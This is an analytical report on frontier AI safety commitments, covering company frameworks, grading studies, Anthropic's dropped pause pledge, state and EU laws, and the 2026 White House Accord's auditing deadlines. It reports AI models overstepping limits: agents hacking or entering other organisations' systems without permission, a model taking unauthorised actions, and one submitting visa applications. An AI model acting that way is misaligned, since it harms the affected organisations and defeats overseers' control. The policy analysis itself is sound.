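### Who published a framework

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

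The table combines that list with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which examined five of the frameworks in detail. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon describe their February 2025 frameworks.

| Signatory | First framework | Thresholds | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes, mostly in words | Depends on what competitors do |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes, mostly in words | Halt at the "critical" level |
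| Google | May 2024 | Yes, in words | Review before release; earlier pause pledge gone |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes, a few with test scores | Weaker than in 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Yes, with test scores | None that is automatic |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Pause in development and deployment |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Deployment only |
| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia | 2024 or 2025 | Outside the index | Outside the index |
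| IBM, Samsung | Partial documents only | No | No |
| 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | No | No |

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their safety frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the Seoul deadline probably made them write something. This is stronger evidence that a promise caused an action than most of the evidence from governments, although the action was writing a document. xAI published a draft and said it would finish it within three months, but took six.

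The companies that published no framework clearly missed the deadline. They include Mistral, the leading AI developer in France, which hosted the Paris summit. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no public framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. The commitments include no penalty for failing to publish and don't assign anyone to check.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, never signed the Seoul commitments. They instead signed domestic safety commitments drafted by a research institute under China's industry ministry, but neither has published a framework.

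### What the graders found

The most careful grading of company promises covers a set made before Seoul. In July 2023 the White House got seven AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, on matters such as testing, security and research, and nine more companies signed up over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

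Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, then settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run a copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies each scored two-thirds or less.

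A zero meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a company with good security has reasons to keep the details private. Some high scores are equally doubtful. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, so they passed automatically. Every company got credit for describing what its models can do, which it would want to tell customers anyway. Like the G20's scores, these scores cannot distinguish keeping a promise from carrying on as before. Wang and colleagues recognise this and recommend that companies report what they changed because of their commitments.

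The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Von Stein found a similar pattern among IMF members, where willing governments joined the treaty and it then got credit for their conduct.

The frameworks that companies published after Seoul scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded 12 of them on how well they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the median was about 18%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by doing only what at least one competitor already does. The paper also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company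 had kept them.

The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators instead of using a fixed formula. The experts drew on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table shows these grades beside the White House scores. The last column covers a separate scheme in which companies report on themselves.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | G7 report |
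|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | B− | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google | 77% | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | C− | D+ | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F | No |
| Zhipu | Did not sign | D− | D− | No |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F | No |

The institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge. One of its indicators is whether a company's leaders have endorsed the institute's own statement calling for that ban. Still, it ranks the companies in much the same order as Wang and colleagues' study, which had no such indicator.

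### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 scheme grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they apply the code by answering a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incidents. The OECD publishes their answers in full.

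Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have submitted substantial reports, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta, xAI and Mistral have not, although all three are based in G7 countries. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based outside the G7.

The scheme makes companies easier to compare because they all answer the same questions. The OECD also publishes the answers, whereas UNESCO lets each government keep its answers private. But the OECD doesn't check the answers, and the companies with the least to show can decline to take part.

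### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement the next level's safeguards in time. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

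The third version, of 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The policy now lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do, and more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will follow the second list only when it is confident that its main competitors are doing the same. It has since revised the policy four times, most recently in July.

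Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them. They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness and growth first.
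- **Cost.** One company could not meet the highest safety levels by itself. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

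The argument is coherent, and a pause by one company might achieve little, but every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Making a pledge depend on competitors also means that it lapses when competition is fierce, which is when a pledge to pause is most useful. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge before anything had tested it.

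Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. The institute still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its framework, partly because the new version added some checks. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. Another outside reviewer will check about once a year whether the company has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

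Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments depends on how one reads the clause that lets companies change their approach. The clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the fourth, which requires a company to stop if it fails to keep risks below a threshold. On a loose reading, a company can revise that duty as long as it publicly explains why, which Anthropic did at length. A stricter reading lets companies change how they keep risks below the threshold, but not whether they stop when they fail. The commitments make no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. The stricter reading seems closer to the purpose of the text, but the looser one fits its words at least as well.

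The signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has one of the best testing programmes in the industry, so if its tests are often too unclear to tell, as it says, then probably no signatory is fully meeting that condition.

### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI had made a narrower change ten months earlier. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, the adjustment must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

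Both companies have therefore made their caution depend partly on their competitors, but OpenAI has kept more of its stopping rule. Its framework has two levels of dangerous capability, "high" and "critical", and still requires the company to halt development at the critical level until it has adequate safeguards. The critical level is hard to reach, because OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's executives can also reject the advice of its internal safety group, though a committee of the board can overrule them.

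The institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments as well. Under xAI's framework, a model's benefits may outweigh the risks a particular test finds, so a bad result does not automatically trigger a pause.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development if other leading developers did so too, but none offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals also did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

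### Two pauses in 2026

Companies stopped some work in 2026, after they had weakened their promises to do so. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces that pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

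Companies will therefore sometimes stop without a binding rule. But both pauses followed incidents, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop because of a test result alone. The Seoul commitments were also supposed to let people know in advance when a company would stop, and outsiders could not have predicted either pause or its length from any published framework.

Anthropic's current policy does not make the next pause easier to predict. For example, it sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company would treat that threshold as met if it observed or expected progress at twice the normal rate and automation was a plausible cause. The measures Anthropic plans to take on its own at that point are more security research, closer monitoring and published risk reports, and they do not include a halt.

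### From promise to law

Three laws require some of what the companies promised. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Anthropic says its policy helped to inform all three, and GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for them. So the voluntary promises spread into binding law, which the OECD principles rarely did. The table shows which parts of the promises carried over.

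| Seoul duty | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Give it to the regulator; publish a summary if necessary |
| Set thresholds | Describe how the company sets and checks its own | Same | Set measurable levels of acceptable risk |
| Refuse to develop or deploy | No | No | Partly |
| Be open about it | Publish the framework; report serious incidents to the state within 15 days | Same, but within 72 hours | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
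| Penalty (none at Seoul) | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws make the promise to publish a legal duty and require companies to follow what they publish. California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a framework that describes how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it widely inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's.

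Neither state law requires a developer to withhold a dangerous model. A company could find that its model poses a catastrophic risk, explain in its framework why it releases such models, and release it without breaking this part of either law. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version the governor agreed to left out the ban.

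The laws may even discourage companies from promising to stop. If a framework contains a stopping rule, the state can fine the company for ignoring it, but a company that deletes the rule only has to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic dropped its pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and no evidence shows that the law influenced the decision. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and says that its Responsible Scaling Policy covers risks more extreme than those in the statute.

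Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. That would address the graders' complaint that outsiders cannot check companies' claims, though the auditor would still judge each company against its own framework.

The EU has kept the most. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the Act, though it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that sign it must decide whether to develop, release or use a model according to whether its risks are acceptable. That is close to the duty to stop, except that the company defines what is acceptable and makes the first judgement. The Commission can disagree and restrict the model's access to the European market.

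Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Mistral has published no framework, though it may have given the Commission one that the public cannot see. That would be lawful in Europe but would not meet the commitment Mistral made at Seoul.

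The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it has no comparable way to stop an American company from training one in the United States and using it there. Anthropic's threshold concerns research that a model would do inside a company's own laboratory. The Seoul commitments covered training and internal use in any country.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that lawmakers should start with transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because these will provide evidence for stricter rules later and avoid rigid requirements that do little for safety. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that he also expects very powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time for a second round of laws. Both points have some force. Lawmakers who wrote precise rules in 2024 would probably have chosen tests that the next models made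 useless. But the companies had already promised at Seoul not to build models they could not make safe, and the American laws could have required them to keep that promise without specifying any tests.

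## What does each explanation predict for frontier safety commitments?

California and New York let a company delete a promise to stop, as long as it publishes the change. Most frontier safety commitments therefore last only as long as their signatories want to keep them. How long that is depends on why signatories break promises, and the explanations differ on which promises should fail first.

The table lists testable predictions from the three explanations, and from change of government, for both governments and companies. For a company, the equivalent of a change of government is a new owner or chief executive. Cells in the same row with the same symbol contain the same prediction.

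| | Cheap talk | Slow norms | Lack of means | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises that should last | Inexpensive ones † | Simple ones that most peers already keep | Ones that need little money or expertise † | Ones in statute, or that all the main parties support |
| What should break them | A launch, or a lead over rivals, that the signatory would have to give up | A leading country or company that openly rejects the norm | Models that outgrow the available tests, or experts who leave | An election |
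| First warning | Softer wording before the promise has cost anything | Signatories attack the norm instead of making excuses § | Missed technical deadlines and unfilled posts | New leaders attack their predecessors' policy § |
| Remedy that should work | Penalties and verification ‡ | Time, and critics at home | Money, staff and technical guidance | Statute ‡ |
| What would count against it | A signatory makes a large sacrifice to keep a promise when nobody could punish it for breaking it | Years of organised criticism change nothing | Well-funded signatories neglect duties that are easy to carry out | Promises collapse while the same people are in charge |

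When different explanations predict the same outcome, observing that outcome can't settle which one is right. Governments may have failed to set the risk thresholds they planned at Seoul because they were unwilling to accept the drawbacks, or because they did not know how. A rich signatory's failure to meet an easy commitment would be more informative, because a lack of means could not explain it.

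The two explanations that share the second symbol both support a law with fines, but they differ on a law without them. Such a law would still slow down a new government, which would have to persuade legislators to repeal it, but it would do little about signatories that never meant to comply.

The warnings marked with the third symbol are hard to interpret when they come from new leaders, because the change in leadership could also explain them. One example is the Trump administration's commerce secretary attacking the idea of AI safety in 2025. Countries where nobody new has taken office provide clearer evidence. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name that year under the same government that had inherited the institute, which suggests that elections were not the only cause.

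All these cases come from the record that the explanations are meant to explain, so we would expect the explanations to fit them. A fairer test needs a commitment whose outcome nobody knows yet.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed such a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's term for AI), on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House lists as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

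- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.

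The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text creates no legal duties, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public.

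The companies had a large part in writing the text. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped to shape it. Companies that draft their own duties are unlikely to choose burdensome ones. But neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed, even though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the Accord. This counts slightly against the cheap-talk explanation, since a text with no penalties should be easy to sign.

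The Accord requires more change from some companies than from others. Anthropic already has outside reviewers, so hiring an auditor may change little there. Meta and xAI have not even reported on themselves under the G7 scheme. If those two submit to a serious audit, that will be much better evidence that the Accord works than if Anthropic does.

### The deadlines

The Accord originally had no timetable, but officials and the six companies agreed on one at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its independent board committee should have met to review compliance.

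Some of the wording is already soft. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet in time. The minimum standards are internal, so each company can decide how demanding its own will be. As of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and no date had been set for the auditors to finish. The five commitments don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

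The table shows what each explanation leads one to expect at the two deadlines and a year after the second.

| Date | Cheap talk | Slow norms | Lack of means | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | All six name a team and an auditor, but give the auditor a narrow job | All six do so, because nobody wants to be the exception | Some struggle to find a qualified auditor | No effect, because Trump is still president |
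| 31 January 2027 | Standards that describe what each company already does | Standards that resemble one another | Late or vague standards, especially for keeping models from hacking | No effect |
| 31 January 2028 | Findings stay private, and no audit delays a launch | Companies publish findings, and Microsoft or Amazon hires an auditor too | Better audits at companies that have paid for them | The Accord still stands, because the next president takes office in January 2029 |

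We will learn the least from the December deadline. Most of the six companies already have safety staff and could call some of them the internal team, and companies this rich can easily sign a contract with an auditor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of all six meeting the deadline is 90% if the Accord is cheap talk and 95% if the norms explanation is right. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, and considered no others, should raise the probability of the norms explanation from 50% to about 51% after six announcements.

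Publication of an auditor's critical findings would be far more informative. Suppose the chance that at least one company publishes such findings by January 2028 is 10% under the cheap talk explanation and 40% under the norms explanation. If one does, the probability of the norms explanation rises from 50% to 80%, but if none does, it falls only to 40%, because both explanations made that outcome more likely than not.

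A missed deadline in December would count slightly against the cheap-talk explanation, which predicts that companies keep promises this easy. A lack of means would explain it better, because few organisations can audit a frontier model and several companies may want the same ones at once. But a company that had not looked very hard could also claim that no suitable auditor was available. The terms it offered auditors, particularly how much access they would have to unreleased models, would help show whether it had made a serious effort.

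The government may yet add some pressure. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. That period ends on about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the second deadline. The task force's leaders had warned companies that reporting incidents late and failing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". One of the leaders is building a system for companies to report hacks and other problems early.

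That warning followed an accident. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force first acted after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited. The cheap-talk explanation predicts that if the task force punishes a company for missing a deadline, the others will take the remaining deadlines more seriously, but that they will learn to ignore the warning if the task force only repeats it.

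Lawsuits are another possible penalty. OpenAI already faces a class action over the hack of Hugging Face, and Anthropic has told prospective investors to expect "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An auditor's report could help the people who sue, so company lawyers may want the auditor to write down as little as possible. A company might therefore keep its audit secret because it fears lawsuits, even if it cares about safety.

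### The bills in Congress

A law could make such duties binding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
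|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Signed, voluntary | Bill, since revised | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Who judges the models | The company and an auditor it hires | A federal evaluation regime | A federal evaluation regime | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval first | Yes, if the model is dangerous |

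Under the cheap-talk explanation, the power to block a model is the kind of penalty that safety commitments need, because a company would lose money just when it was tempted to break its promise. The administration has so far avoided taking this power. It set up a voluntary review of new models in June, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the government got no authority to approve or block launches.

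A new regulator would also need people who could judge the models. If it gets no more money than the existing American testing centre, the lack-of-means explanation predicts that it will approve models it has barely examined.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap and reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not enacted when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, between the Accord's two deadlines, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

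Supporters of self-regulation see the Accord as more than a stopgap. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards an industry standard but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies can change their own standard faster than Congress can amend a statute, which is an advantage when models change every few months, but this freedom also lets them weaken the standard.

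Signatories may also try to shape whatever law replaces the Accord. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. That is one commentator's reading, but it shows why "statute" is too broad a remedy, since a weak federal law could keep a weak promise in place for years.

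### Why frontier promises might fare worse

All of these predictions rest on an inference from general AI principles, which mostly concern things like transparency and skills, to promises about a few very powerful models. The inference could be too optimistic.

Frontier safety commitments can be much more expensive to keep than a ministry's promise to publish a register of its algorithms, which takes some staff time and risks embarrassment. A company that abandons a frontier model may lose billions of dollars, while everyone else shares the benefit of avoiding any disaster the model would have caused.

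Rivalry makes safety commitments even harder to implement. A company that pauses may lose its lead, and its government may fear that another country will take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have already made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. By contrast, Norway would not become less secure relative to Sweden by giving rejected loan applicants better explanations.

Frontier promises also tend to become demanding all at once. A promise to stop at a dangerous level requires almost nothing of a company until a model reaches that level, so the company can comply for years without showing that it would stop. The record on general principles has no close equivalent, because a government that neglects transparency usually does so from the start, when observers can still see it and complain.

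### Why they might fare better

Far fewer signatories have to cooperate under the Accord. If each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping a promise, all six signatories would keep it 53% of the time, compared with 12% for 20 companies. In practice, companies watch one another, so one breach could quickly lead to others. But six companies can also meet in one room to sort out a dispute, as they did in December. The Accord leaves out the leading Chinese developers, however, who may matter more than any missing American company.

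Some frontier duties are also easier to check than "fairness". Outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, for example. The history of arms control suggests that being able to check compliance matters even between enemies. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where others could detect an explosion from far away, and none of them has tested there since. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it with a huge weapons programme.

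By that standard, frontier AI commitments are mixed. Outsiders can readily see a new auditor, as they can a nuclear test, but a model that crosses a danger threshold inside a company's laboratory can stay hidden, like a secret weapons programme. Compliance is often hardest to observe for the duties that would prevent the most harm.

The third reason for optimism is that an accident at any one signatory could hurt them all. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident could have ruined the whole industry. The institute was backed by a government regulator that could shut a plant down. The American chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, but its programme at first had no outside checks or real penalties.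 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies.

The Accord is somewhere between the two. It provides for outside auditors, which the chemical programme lacked, but no regulator will step in if a company ignores them.

Fear of accidents clearly helped to produce the Accord. Mascellino links the clause on hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, including four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission. If fear makes companies keep their commitments, they would do more about hacking than about biological weapons, where no comparable accident has happened. Their efforts would also fade if 2027 passes without another accident.

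The record on general AI principles probably understates how often governments and companies will keep frontier commitments to set something up, such as an institute, an audit or a safety framework. They have already carried out many of these. The record is more likely to overstate how often they will keep promises to stop, because the general principles never required anyone to give up so much.

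### Too few cases for a base rate

A forecaster would normally start from a base rate, the share of similar promises that people kept in the past. The obvious sample is the seven texts and bodies that governments signed or joined between 2019 and 2024, from the OECD principles to the two Seoul texts. Each could count as a success if governments mostly did the hardest thing it called for. The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Declaration might pass, because several governments built testing institutes and linked them, and the base rate would then be two out of seven, or 29%.

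That figure is very imprecise because it rests on only seven cases. Even if they were independent draws from a larger set of similar promises, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 71%.

They are not independent either. The G20 copied its principles from the OECD, many of the same governments signed nearly everything, and one American election affected several of the texts at once. Statisticians can estimate how much information such related cases contain. If the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.5, seven cases are worth

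7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75

independent ones. The 0.5 is a guess, but any plausible figure would make the sample smaller than it looks.

The rate also depends on what counts as success. An observer who counted a text as a success if any government had acted on it could report a rate close to 100%, much as the G20's graders did for the New Delhi promise. The companies' Seoul commitments would add more signatories but only one more text, and those signatories were competing with one another under the same political conditions.

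Waiting does not guarantee a better sample either. Seven years is long enough to see whether governments wrote strategies, but no government has yet had to decide whether to stop a popular model for crossing an agreed threshold, because no such threshold exists. An untested promise should be counted as neither kept nor broken. It would be more useful to estimate separately how likely each duty is to be kept, starting with how burdensome it would be on the day it took effect and whether anyone outside would notice a breach.
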